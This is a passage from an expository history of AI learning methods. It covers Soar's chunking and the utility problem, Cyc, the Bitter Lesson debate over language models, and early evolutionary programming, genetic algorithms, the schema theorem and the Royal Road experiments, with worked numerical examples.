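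| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. But on the magic square, just five new rules made matching 25 times slower per action and quadrupled the total matching time. The last four tasks were the only ones with this problem among several dozen that people had tried on Soar, so learning usually helped. But nobody could guarantee it would help on the next task, and a system meant to run by itself needs that guarantee.

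Matching can be slow because Soar has to find every way in which the conditions of its rules fit the working memory. In the grid task, Soar has to reach a point four steps away, and each point has four neighbours. Without chunks, it looks at four neighbours per step and a heuristic picks one, so the journey takes 16 partial matches. The chunk it learns from this journey is roughly "if you are at x, and x connects to y, y to z, z to w and w to the destination, go to y." To apply the chunk, Soar has to trace every four-step path that starts at x, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches for a single step. For a path of p steps, the number is (4^(p+1) − 4)/3, or about 1.4 million when p is ten.

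Chunking had moved the search into the matcher, where heuristics could no longer guide it. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) explain that a chunk leaves out the control rules that guided the original search. This makes the chunk more general without making it wrong, but the matcher then has to explore all the paths those rules had excluded. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program to find the best order in which to test a chunk's conditions. It cut the matching work for slow chunks by a factor of two to three, but it could take an hour to order a single rule, and the matching work still grew exponentially.

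Steven Minton had found the same difficulty in PRODIGY, a planning program that used means-ends analysis as GPS did and learned rules for choosing between alternatives. In *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988), he argues that a learned rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the program spends checking whether it applies. Researchers call this difficulty the *utility problem*. If a rule applies in a fraction f of decisions, saves time s whenever it applies and takes time m to check, it is worth keeping only if f × s is greater than m. For example, a rule that takes two milliseconds to check and saves one second when it applies will slow the program down if it applies less than once in 500 decisions.

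PRODIGY therefore chose which examples to learn from, simplified its new rules so that they were faster to check, and tracked how much time each rule took and saved. It discarded rules that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, a review of Minton's book, reports that it typically kept only about 20 per cent of its new rules. With those rules, PRODIGY ran two to three times faster on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop, and was almost as fast as with rules that people had written. Most of the useful rules came from choices that had failed or had undone earlier progress.

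A two- or threefold gain is useful but smaller than one might have hoped, because a rule that removes bad choices at every step should save more as problems get longer. Zito-Wolf found no clear sign of this growing saving in Minton's results.

PRODIGY's estimates of how much its rules saved were also unreliable. It faced a problem of *credit assignment*, which means deciding which of many earlier steps or parts deserve credit for a success. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, point out that PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and treated rules as if they did not affect one another. If two rules prevent the same wasted search, each may get credit for the whole saving, though the program needs only one of them. Gratch and DeJong found that PRODIGY could end up ten times slower than before it learned anything.

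Their own program, COMPOSER, estimated how much time each candidate rule would have saved, without applying the rule. It adopted the best rule once the data showed, with about 90 per cent confidence, that the rule helped. It then discarded its estimates for the other rules and measured them again, because a rule's value depends on which rules are already in use. This procedure is hill climbing on sets of rules. COMPOSER did better than the four methods they compared it with in all three test domains, in one of them by adopting no rules.

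Soar's designers did not want to keep accounts of this kind. Soar could not inspect its own rules, and Tambe and colleagues distrusted any fixed mechanism that would override those rules. A time limit on matching, for instance, might stop a rule that controlled an important device just when it was needed. Tambe and colleagues changed the representation instead. In the new version of the grid task, separate links called "up", "down", "left" and "right" replace the four interchangeable "connected" links at each point. The chunk for the same journey now specifies "up, right, up, right" and needs 4 partial matches instead of 340.

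That chunk works only for destinations two steps up and two to the right, so Soar needs 25 such rules to replace the general one, and together they require 100 partial matches. For ten-step paths it needs 121 rules, which require 1,210 matches, while the single general rule would require 1.4 million. On the magic square, chunking increased the running time from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds with the old representation but cut it from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds with the new one. The eight-puzzle also became much faster, but Soar had to learn 86 chunks instead of 11, and the experimenters chose the extra practice problems by hand. According to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper on the same problem, restricting the language in this way can greatly increase the number of rules that a task requires.

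Even rules that took little computation to use would not have been enough for general intelligence. Chunking and PRODIGY's method both restate what a program's knowledge already implies. Zito-Wolf notes that such learning cannot absorb anything new, such as a generalisation from observed cases. It can make a bad chess program play faster, but not better. Soar could learn new facts if someone supplied them. Its developers later added reinforcement learning, a memory for facts and a memory for past events, but the knowledge still had to come from outside the program.

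### Cyc and the bet on common sense

Douglas Lenat thought that missing knowledge was the main obstacle. His earlier programs had made promising discoveries and then stalled, and he concluded that a machine needed a large stock of common sense to keep going. In 1984 he started the Cyc project to supply that knowledge.

Lenat (1995) began with the ambiguity of ordinary language. In "the box is in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure, since a box does not fit inside a writing instrument. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve such ambiguities, but that a program could easily resolve this one if it knew a few facts about boxes and pens. The program could not learn those facts by reading, because it needed them in order to read. Lenat proposed to "prime the pump" by having people write a million axioms by hand. He expected the program to learn on its own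 after that, because learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows.

Cyc's staff wrote these axioms in a logical language. Some axioms held without exception and others only by default, so Cyc could infer that Pingu flies because Pingu is a bird, then withdraw the inference when given the fact that Pingu is a penguin. The staff also divided the knowledge into contexts, so that "Socrates is alive" could be true in 430 BC and false today.

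A million axioms were not enough for Cyc, and Lenat kept raising the target. In 1991 he hoped that Cyc would have about ten million facts by 1994 or 1995 and would then learn more easily by reading than from its staff. Ten years later he hoped for 100 million by 2007. In *Cyc*, an April 2025 history of the project, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work. That is about 15,000 rules per person-year, at less than seven dollars per rule. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse.

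More knowledge also meant more work for the program using it. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A single general method of inference proved too slow, and Cycorp eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised ones. Soar's chunks had run into the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, because every fact that might be relevant adds to the time needed to find the ones that are.

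Cyc's admirers make a more modest case than Lenat did. Stephen Wolfram, who created the Mathematica software, agrees "wholeheartedly" that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world, though he never used Cyc. Cyc can also show how it reached an answer. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and see why the system had chosen each patient. Cyc's underlying aim has supporters too. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), 32 researchers write that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge persists in AI.

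These are good reasons to want a reliable database of facts, but they do not support the prediction that a machine given enough hand-written facts would start learning by itself. The evidence against Lenat's claim about statistics is stronger. By 2020 language models, which learn mostly by predicting words in large amounts of text, could resolve about nine in ten of the sentences in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test built from ambiguities much like his. Lenat was right that a program needs to know about boxes and pens, but wrong that people had to write that knowledge down for it.

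### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the whole history of AI follows this pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods which exploit computing power win in the long run "by a large margin". Researchers usually design their programs as if the available computing power were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, and before long a simpler method with much more computation overtakes the careful design. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep using more computation. He calls the lesson bitter because building in our own ideas about thinking helps at first and is satisfying.

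Chess supports the argument, though less clearly than people often suppose. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, while programs that tried to choose moves as people do had fallen far behind. But Deep Blue judged those positions using thousands of features that its designers had developed partly by hand and with help from grandmasters. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, provided better evidence twenty years later. It started with the rules, learned by playing itself, and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, in a 100-game match without losing a game.

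Go is the clearest case because researchers could compare a program that learned from people with one that did not. AlphaGo learned from the games of strong human players before it played against itself, and it defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. Starting from human play was therefore unnecessary in Go, and probably a handicap in the long run.

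In computer vision, programmers once specified the features a program should look for, such as edges and distinctive points. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet learned its own features from 1.2 million photographs. Its first five guesses missed the correct label on about 15 per cent of test images, against 26 per cent for the next best entry in the same contest.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which disputes the idea that large amounts of computation have replaced human ingenuity. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarises his argument that the successful systems depended on structures that people had designed, so they were never pure search and learning. AlexNet, for example, uses *convolution*, a human-designed technique that applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so the network does not have to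 learn separately to recognise a cat on the left and a cat on the right. People had also labelled the photographs, and engineers had designed the graphics chips that made the training affordable.

In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge therefore made up for a shortage of data but became a hindrance once data were plentiful. This fits Sutton's account of why human knowledge helps in the short run. But Brooks can fairly answer that people designed the new network too, and that in many fields nobody has the equivalent of 300 million images.

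The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson*, accepts that general methods combined with computation keep outperforming other approaches, but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for this to continue. Unlike the problems Lenat cared about, chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can generate as much practice as its owners can pay for.

### Which side do language models support?

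Large language models are the most general AI systems so far, and both sides can cite them as evidence. Their builders trained a fairly uniform network to predict the next piece of text, without starting from a theory of how people think, and its abilities grew with the amount of data and computation. But the text came from people. A language model learns from explanations, arguments and worked solutions that record much of what humanity knows, which is the material Lenat's staff were trying to write down.

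Sutton does not regard language models as a clear example of his bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also rely on a lot of human knowledge. He described them as mimicking people without having goals of their own in the world, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He said that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

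Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered in an essay the next month that animals do not start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already shaped its brain. Karpathy called training on internet text a crude substitute for evolution, a practical way to give a network a starting point for further learning. On this view, human text takes the place of the simple child's mind that Turing wanted to start from, though the text is far from a blank notebook.

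Sutton's essay makes two claims, and separating them makes the disagreement easier to judge. The first is that researchers should not build their theories of thinking into a machine. Language models are strong evidence for this, since they succeeded at common sense and open-ended conversation where Soar and Cyc did not. The second is that machines should not depend on what people already know. Language models are evidence against this, at least so far, because human knowledge turned out to be extremely valuable once a program could absorb it from ordinary writing, without anyone translating it into rules. Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. This is closer to what Sutton recommends, but the model is still trained on human text first.

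Cognitive architectures remain in use, though in a smaller role. Psychologists use ACT-R to model memory, attention and skills such as driving. Researchers use Soar to study how robots and simulated agents can learn tasks from instruction, and some have connected it to language models, which can supply knowledge that programmers once had to write. In 2025 Laird and two colleagues pointed out that designs from the older architectures were reappearing in agents built on language models. These agents typically have a working memory, a long-term store and a cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Many also save notes on problems they have solved, much as Soar saved chunks. They face a version of the utility problem, because they have to find the right note and spend time and computation on every note they read.

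## What went wrong in the first attempts to evolve programs?

While Newell and Simon studied how people solve problems, other researchers tried to get computers to write their own programs by random change and selection. People came up with the idea independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *Digital Genesis* (2015), a paper on computers, evolution and artificial life. Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tested it at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1957.

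Friedberg explained his reasons in a student newspaper article, The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958). Nobody could say precisely how to translate a language or practise a profession, so to have a machine do such things, people would have to either turn them into exact sciences or build a machine that did not need exact instructions.

### Friedberg's learning machine

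Friedberg invented a very simple computer called Herman and simulated it on an IBM 704. A program for Herman has 64 instructions, each in its own numbered location. One task was to compute the AND of two binary digits, which is 1 if both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and to put the answer in a particular place. Two further routines, the Teacher and the Learner, supplied the selection and the variation:

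1. The Learner fills the 64 locations with instructions, at random to begin with.
2. Herman runs the program, and the Teacher marks the result as a success or a failure.
3. After a success, the Learner gives credit to every instruction in the program, in the location where it stood.
4. The Learner changes the program and runs it again. Over many trials it comes to favour, for each location, the instruction Friedberg describes as "most often associated with a successful result".

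The machine did learn a few extremely simple tasks, but it made several hundred thousand errors in learning one of the simplest that Friedberg could think of. Minsky reported in his 1961 survey that learning took about a thousand times longer than expected from pure chance, which would mean ignoring all the scores and drawing a completely new program for each trial. Friedberg told the Crimson that the machine had succeeded, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about."

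Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, changed how the machine generated programs and assigned credit, and sometimes started it off with a few useful instructions. The machine then did only a little worse than chance. They also ran versions without the scoring mechanism and concluded from the comparison that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn.

Minsky disagreed. He thought each improvement had merely made the changes to the program larger and more random, bringing the machine closer to picking new programs at random. He wanted to see at least some results better than chance before anyone argued that the learning mechanism worked. His test is the right one for a practical method, but the comparison could still be correct, because scoring might help a machine that changes its program in small steps even if it still does worse than one that takes large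 steps.

### Why it did worse than chance

The Learner did worse than guessing, which Friedberg himself blamed partly on plateaus. Suppose that 60 of the 64 instructions have no effect on the answer, perhaps because Herman never reaches them. If the Learner changes one instruction at random, the new program behaves exactly like the old one fifteen times out of sixteen. Most of the Learner's trials therefore repeat the same failure, whereas drawing a new program each time gives a fresh chance of success.

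Minsky thought that when hill climbing is used on really difficult problems, a greater trouble than local optima "lies in finding any significant peak at all". Many people at the time supposed that local optima were the chief obstacle, and Minsky agreed that they could be troublesome. On a smooth hill, the effort of finding the way up grows only in proportion to the number of things one can adjust, but most interesting problems become exponentially harder as that number grows.

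Minsky blamed the rest of the failure on credit assignment. For example, a program might work only if locations 1 and 2 hold matching instructions, either both A or both B. Half of all random programs would succeed, but A and B would each appear in location 1 in half of the successes and half of the failures, and the same would be true of location 2. The scores for single instructions would therefore stay about equal however many trials the Learner ran, because only the pair of instructions predicts success.

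Credit for a working program therefore belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. But the Learner cannot keep a score for every group. If each location could hold any of 100 instructions, there would be 6,400 scores for single instructions, about 20 million for pairs and about 42 billion for groups of three.

Instructions can also earn credit when the program is wrong. The correct answer to AND is 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. If the Teacher checks one random pair at a time, a program that always answers 0 succeeds in three trials out of four on average, and all its instructions earn credit each time.

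Minsky found the same difficulty in any long task with a single result at the end. If winning a game of chess involves a million decisions, a program could give each a millionth of the credit, but this works only when the decisions are nearly independent. He agreed with Newell that a program should break the task into subgoals and learn from success or failure at each one.

### The cost of rewarding only complete success

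Suppose that only one of 300,000 programs performs a task, and that all the others score 0. After a thousand failures, a searcher who never repeats a program has improved the odds on the next trial from 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 299,000. The searcher can rule out the programs already tried, but because they all scored 0, their scores don't help in choosing which program to try next.

Suppose that a larger task consists of two independent tasks of this kind, and that the Teacher rewards a program only if it does both. The chance of success in one trial is 1/300,000 × 1/300,000, so a random search needs about 90 billion trials on average, which would have taken a computer of the late 1950s perhaps a million hours, or more than a century. If the Teacher rewards each part separately, the two searches need about 600,000 trials in total. Each further part multiplies the number of trials by 300,000 if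 the Teacher rewards only the whole, but adds only 300,000 trials if it rewards each part.

Friedberg and his colleagues had real success when they divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty. As Minsky pointed out, that experiment did not use the scoring mechanism. It also depended on someone who understood the problem well enough to divide it.

Minsky concluded that a learning machine needs a graded series of problems, each solvable by fairly simple combinations of methods it has already learned. Otherwise, he thought, it would have to start with advanced abilities or search on a scale found "perhaps only in the history of organic evolution".

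### Fogel's predicting machines

Lawrence Fogel, Owens and Walsh gave their programs a task with partial credit. Each program read a sequence of symbols one at a time and predicted the next symbol after each, and its fitness was the share of predictions it got right. Selection could therefore favour a program that was right 70 per cent of the time over one that was right 60 per cent of the time, long before any program was perfect.

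They also chose a simpler representation than a list of computer instructions. A *finite-state machine* is always in one of a fixed number of states. When it reads a symbol, its current state and the symbol together determine what it predicts and which state it enters next. This small example starts in state A and reads the repeating sequence 110110110…

| Current state | Symbol read | Prediction | Next state |
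|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | A |
| A | 0 | 1 | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | A |
| B | 0 | 1 | A |

The machine never leaves state A, so it always predicts 1, and six of its first nine predictions are correct. A mutation then changes the next state in the top row from A to B. The offspring reads the first 1, correctly predicts another 1 and enters state B. It reads the second 1, correctly predicts 0 and returns to A. It then reads the 0 and correctly predicts 1. The offspring gets all nine predictions right, so it replaces its parent.

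The mutation helped only because state B already made the right prediction. If B had predicted 1 after reading a 1, the same mutation would have left the score at six out of nine, and the machine would have needed a second mutation to improve. Even this tiny machine can therefore have plateaus, and a rule that keeps only better offspring would discard the first mutation before the second could happen.

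Fogel's team used five kinds of mutation: changing a prediction, changing a next state, adding a state, deleting a state and changing the starting state. In their first experiments, the machines had to predict the sequence 101110011101, repeated endlessly. The team began with three copies of a five-state machine. In each round, every machine produced one mutated offspring, and the best three of the six survived. After a few rounds, the best machine had to predict a symbol it had not yet seen, which then joined the sequence used for scoring.

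The course slides on *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* report that one of the first four experiments produced perfect predictors after 19 symbols. However, the task did not require much intelligence. Any six symbols in a row in that sequence determine the next one, so a plain table of what followed each group of six would also predict perfectly from the 19th symbol onwards. The evolutionary process did start without such a table or any hint about how much to remember.

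Fogel's team then tried a harder sequence, in which the nth symbol is 1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise. The machines learned to predict it quite well while shrinking to very few states. This was possible because primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Only 168 of the first thousand numbers are prime, so a machine that always predicts 0 is right 83 per cent of the time over that range. In response, the team changed the objective to give much more credit for correctly predicting a prime. The machines then learned to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime, and showed some sign of doing the same with multiples of 5.

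The finite-state machines could never have learned to recognise every prime. Once a machine predicts perfectly, each prediction matches the next symbol it reads, so it is in effect running on its own output. Because it has a limited number of states, that output must eventually settle into a repeating cycle, whereas the pattern of primes never does.

The evolved machines also predicted symbols better than people who saw ten symbols at a time. They did worse at classifying patterns. The experimenters had prepared sixteen signals in four groups of similar shape, and evolved a machine to predict each signal. They hoped that each machine would also predict the other signals in its group. Each machine predicted its own signal very well, but its scores on the others did not reveal the groups. Lawrence Fogel thought that a program did not need to judge similarity as people do. That is a fair defence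 of a different kind of intelligence, but the goal of the experiment was to find groups that people had chosen.

### How reliable was the method?

Twenty years later, Lawrence Fogel and his son David repeated the work on faster computers, using the same twelve-symbol sequence (Fogel and Fogel, 1986, *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*). Thirty earlier runs had not produced a single perfect predictor. When they set the chance of adding a state at 30 per cent and of deleting one at 10 per cent, ten runs produced five perfect predictors. The choice of mutations evidently mattered a great deal, and the experimenters still had to make it. *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, a later paper by Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, let these choices evolve too, by giving each machine its own mutation settings.

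Fogel and Fogel also tried keeping offspring that were only as good as their parents, which lets a machine keep changing even when no mutation improves its score. Results were slightly better. One run found a perfect machine with eight states by the 63rd prediction. The full run made 196 predictions and tested 12,603 offspring.

Noise caused more trouble. Fogel and Fogel gave each symbol a one-in-six chance of being wrong, so even perfect knowledge of the cycle would give only 83 per cent correct predictions. Their best run reached about 65 per cent, and their worst was no better than a coin toss. Because eight of the twelve symbols in the cycle are ones, a machine that always predicted 1 would have scored about 61 per cent. The evolved machines quickly grew to the limit of 25 states and used many of those states to fit random errors in the symbols they had already been given.

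Minsky had stated the main objection to such work five years before Fogel's book. He doubted that any one simple mechanism, such as hill climbing, could produce an efficient and general problem-solver, and expected a machine to need many mechanisms arranged in hierarchies. He thought learning could be widely useful only if a machine could build new results out of earlier ones. Fogel's machines could grow, but a new state only added a row or two to a table, and the machines had no subroutines that a later machine could use as a single part.

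Evolutionary computation remained little known to most scientists for almost three decades, according to Thomas Bäck, Ulrich Hammel and Hans-Paul Schwefel, whose 1997 survey appears in *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*. They attribute this mainly to the lack of powerful computers, but also to weaknesses in the early methods.

### Mutation in engineering and biology

Mutation and selection worked better on problems where small changes have small effects. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Schwefel were trying to solve engineering problems, especially in fluid-flow experiments, not to produce intelligence. Their simplest evolution strategy has one parent and one offspring. It adds a small random amount to every adjustable number in a design, tests the result and keeps the better of the two.

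Rechenberg worked out how large the changes should be. For a simple bowl-shaped objective with n adjustable numbers, at a distance r from the best design, progress is fastest when the typical change to each number is about 1.224 × r/n. With ten numbers and a distance of 1, this is about 0.12. The changes should shrink as the design approaches the best one, and Schwefel later let their size evolve along with the design. Friedberg could not shrink his changes in this way, because the smallest possible change to a program is one instruction, and changing one instruction can alter everything the program does.

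Hans Bremermann, working in the United States, also studied evolution mainly as a way to optimise, and was one of several people who proposed early forms of the genetic algorithm. Unlike all of them, Nils Barricelli wanted to study how life might evolve and become more complex, so in the 1950s he filled a computer's memory with numbers that copied themselves and interacted.

### Holland's genetic algorithm

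John Holland's genetic algorithm was a response to the weakness of changing one thing at a time. It keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones mainly by *crossover*, which joins part of one candidate to part of another. Holland hoped that selection would find good short pieces of a solution and that crossover would assemble them into larger ones. Minsky had suggested something similar in 1961, that living things must have developed crossing-over early as a way to keep together groups of genes that solve a subproblem. Holland supported his idea with a mathematical result, the schema theorem, and later used genetic algorithms inside systems that learn rules.

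One of David Fogel's illustrations has four strings of five binary digits. Each string stands for a number, and its fitness is the square of that number. The best possible string, 11111, stands for 31 and has a fitness of 961.

| String | Number | Fitness | Share of total fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% |

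To make the next generation, the algorithm carries out three operations:

1. **Selection.** It draws four parents at random, as if spinning a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice equal to its share of the total fitness. A typical draw picks 11000 twice, 01101 and 10011 once each, and 01000 not at all.
2. **Crossover.** It pairs the parents, cuts each pair at a random point and swaps the ends. Cutting 11000 and 10011 after the second digit gives 11011 and 10000. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth gives 01100 and 11001.
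3. **Mutation.** It flips each digit with a small probability, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

Without any mutations, the new strings stand for 27, 16, 12 and 25. Average fitness has risen from about 293 to 439, and the best string, 11011, scores 729, up from the previous best of 576. It combines the start of one parent with the end of another and scores higher than both. Hill climbing from 11000 would have needed two separate bit flips to reach it.

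The same example shows why mutation is necessary. Only 01100 now has a 1 in the third position, and its fitness is 8 per cent of the total. The next four draws have a 71 per cent chance of missing it. If it disappears, crossover can never produce 11111, because no remaining string has a 1 in that position to pass on. Holland therefore treated mutation as a background operation that restores lost digits, and crossover as the main means of search. Real populations are much larger, often a hundred strings or more, so they lose digits more slowly.

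Crossover might also get around the difficulty of joining two tasks. If one string has solved the first half of a problem and another has solved the second half, a single cut in the right place can combine them. But this works only if strings that solve half the problem score higher than strings that solve none of it. When the objective rewards only complete success, every string in the starting population will probably score 0, so selection can't favour any string over another.

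## When does evolutionary search beat simpler search?

How much crossover helps depends on the problem. Holland's general argument for crossover starts from patterns that many strings share, which he called *schemata*. An asterisk in a schema can be 0 or 1, so `1***0` covers the eight five-digit strings that begin with 1 and end with 0.

### The schema theorem

Holland's theorem gives a lower limit on how many strings, on average, will match a schema in the next generation. In the version that White (2014) sets out in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, with some letters changed, it is

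E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H, t) / F(t) × [1 − p × d(H) / (L − 1)] × (1 − q)^o(H).

- H is the schema, and m(H, t) is the number of strings matching it in generation t. E means the expected, or average, value.
- f(H, t) is the mean fitness of those strings, and F(t) is the mean fitness of the whole population.
- p is the chance that a pair of parents undergoes crossover, and q is the chance that mutation flips any given digit.
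- L is the length of the strings.
- d(H) is the *defining length*, the distance between the first and last fixed digits. It is 4 for `1***0`.
- o(H) is the *order*, the number of fixed digits. It is 2 for `1***0`.

The fraction f(H, t) / F(t) represents the effect of selection. The term in square brackets is the chance that crossover does not cut the string between the schema's first and last fixed digits, and the final factor is the chance that mutation leaves all the fixed digits unchanged.

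The four strings from the earlier genetic algorithm example, 01101, 11000, 01000 and 10011, can serve as a test. Their mean fitness is 292.5. Every pair underwent crossover and there were no mutations, so p is 1 and q is 0. The next generation was 11011, 10000, 01100 and 11001.

| Schema | Strings matching it | Their mean fitness | Expected number after selection | Lower limit after crossover | Number in the next generation |
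|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1****` | 11000, 10011 | 468.5 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3 |
| `*10**` | 11000, 01000 | 320 | 2.19 | 1.64 | 2 |
| `1***0` | 11000 | 576 | 1.97 | 0 | 1 |

For the first schema, 2 × 468.5 / 292.5 gives 3.20, and crossover cannot break it up because it has only one fixed digit. For the last schema, `1***0`, every cut falls between the two fixed digits, so the theorem guarantees no matches. One string in the next generation still matched it, because both parents happened to begin with 1. The theorem is an inequality because it leaves out such cases.

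A string of five digits matches 32 schemata, so scoring it gives a little information about all 32. Holland called this *implicit parallelism*, and estimated that a population of n strings usefully processes about n³ schemata per generation. If so, a genetic algorithm would get far more information from each test than a method that considers one string at a time.

The growth of good schemata also soon slows, although the theorem seems to imply that it will be exponential. In the example, strings beginning with 1 were at first 1.60 times as fit as the average. One generation later, they made up three quarters of the population and were only 1.22 times as fit as the average. As White notes, critics therefore objected that the theorem can't be applied repeatedly to predict a whole run, although Riccardo Poli and others later derived exact versions that avoid this problem.

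### From schemata to building blocks

The *building-block hypothesis* is the claim that genetic algorithms work by combining short, low-order, above-average schemata into longer and better ones. The schema theorem does not establish this, because it describes how existing schemata spread, and its formula includes crossover only as something that destroys them.

*The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) shows how little the schema theorem implies. Suppose that 11111 scores 100 and every other five-bit string scores 1. In a population of 11111, 00000, 01010 and 10100, the schema `11***` (strings that start with 11) is about 3.9 times as fit as the average, so it spreads quickly. But if 11111 mates with 00000 and the cut falls after the second digit, the offspring are 11000 and 00111, which both score 1. The schema has spread without making good strings any easier to find.

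Altenberg's alternative to the schema theorem uses Price's theorem, a result from population genetics, to compare a genetic algorithm with random search. The genetic algorithm does better only if the offspring of the parents it selects are more likely to be very fit than strings drawn at random. This depends on how well the representation, the variation operators and the objective match. The schema theorem holds whether or not they match, so it can't explain when a genetic algorithm beats random search.

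Thornton (1999) goes further in *The Building Block Fallacy*, arguing that the schema theorem and the building block hypothesis contradict each other. The theorem favours short schemata whose fitness does not depend on the rest of the string. The hypothesis requires blocks that get longer as they combine, and Thornton thinks it also requires them to affect one another's fitness. If a schema on a 100-digit string is 20 per cent fitter than average and every pair undergoes crossover, the theorem's formula guarantees growth only up to a defining length of 16.

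The argument about length is weaker than it looks, because crossover rarely breaks a long block once the block is common. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) gives a version of the theorem that accounts for this, since crossover does no damage when both parents already match the schema. Blocks can also be worth combining even if they do not affect one another's fitness, since a string with two good blocks can score the sum of their values. Thornton's point about programs and machines is stronger, because the value of one part of a mechanism usually depends on the other parts.

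### The Royal Road experiments

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland tested the hypothesis on problems designed to suit it. They used strings of 64 digits divided into eight blocks of eight. A string earned points for each block of all ones, and more points for completing certain pairs of neighbouring blocks, then groups of four, then all eight. The researchers expected these intermediate rewards to lead the algorithm to the best string, 64 ones.

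With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found it, even when allowed 256,000 fitness evaluations. These results supported the hypothesis, but when the experimenters removed the rewards for pairs and groups of four, the genetic algorithm needed only 427 generations.

They traced the delay to what they called *hitchhiking*. A string that completed a rewarded pair of blocks scored 32, compared with 8 for a string with only one block, so its copies took over the population within a few generations. Those copies also carried whatever zeros the original string had elsewhere. Other strings with useful blocks in those places died out, and the algorithm had to find the blocks again.

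Mitchell, Holland and Forrest then tried an even simpler function, R1, which gives 8 points for each complete block and nothing else. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, they compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs each.

| Method | How it chooses the next string | Mean evaluations to reach 64 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
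| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Tests all 64 single flips and takes the best improvement | Never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Takes the first flip that improves the score | Never within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | Flips one random digit and keeps the change unless the score falls | 6,179 |

Random-mutation hill climbing, the simplest method, beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of about ten on a problem designed to favour genetic algorithms. It succeeded where the two stricter hill climbers failed because it accepts changes that leave the score the same. A single flip can complete a block only if the block already has seven ones, so usually no single flip improves a random string. The stricter climbers then start again from a new random string, while random-mutation hill climbing keeps accepting neutral flips until it completes a block. A comparison with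 only the stricter climbers would have led to the conclusion that the genetic algorithm outperforms hill climbing on this problem.

### Why the hill climber was faster

We can calculate the hill climber's average time in advance. In a block of two digits, any flip from 00 gives a string with a single 1. From there, half of the flips complete the block and half lead back to 00. Reaching 11 therefore takes 3 flips on average from 01 or 10, and 4 from 00. A random starting point needs 2.5 flips on average, since it is already 11 a quarter of the time. The same calculation for a block of eight digits gives 301.2 flips.

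With eight unfinished blocks, the first to be completed takes about 301 flips. Each block receives only an eighth of the flips, but any of the eight may finish first. After that, one flip in eight lands in the finished block and is wasted, so the second block takes about 301 × 8/7 flips. The last takes 301 × 8. The total is

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

which is close to the 6,179 that Mitchell and colleagues measured.

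They also worked out how fast a genetic algorithm could be if nothing went wrong. Their idealised version draws a completely new random string at every step. If the string contains a complete block that is still missing from a saved string, the algorithm copies it across at once. A random string has a 1 in 256 chance of containing any particular block, so the average time is about

256 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 696.

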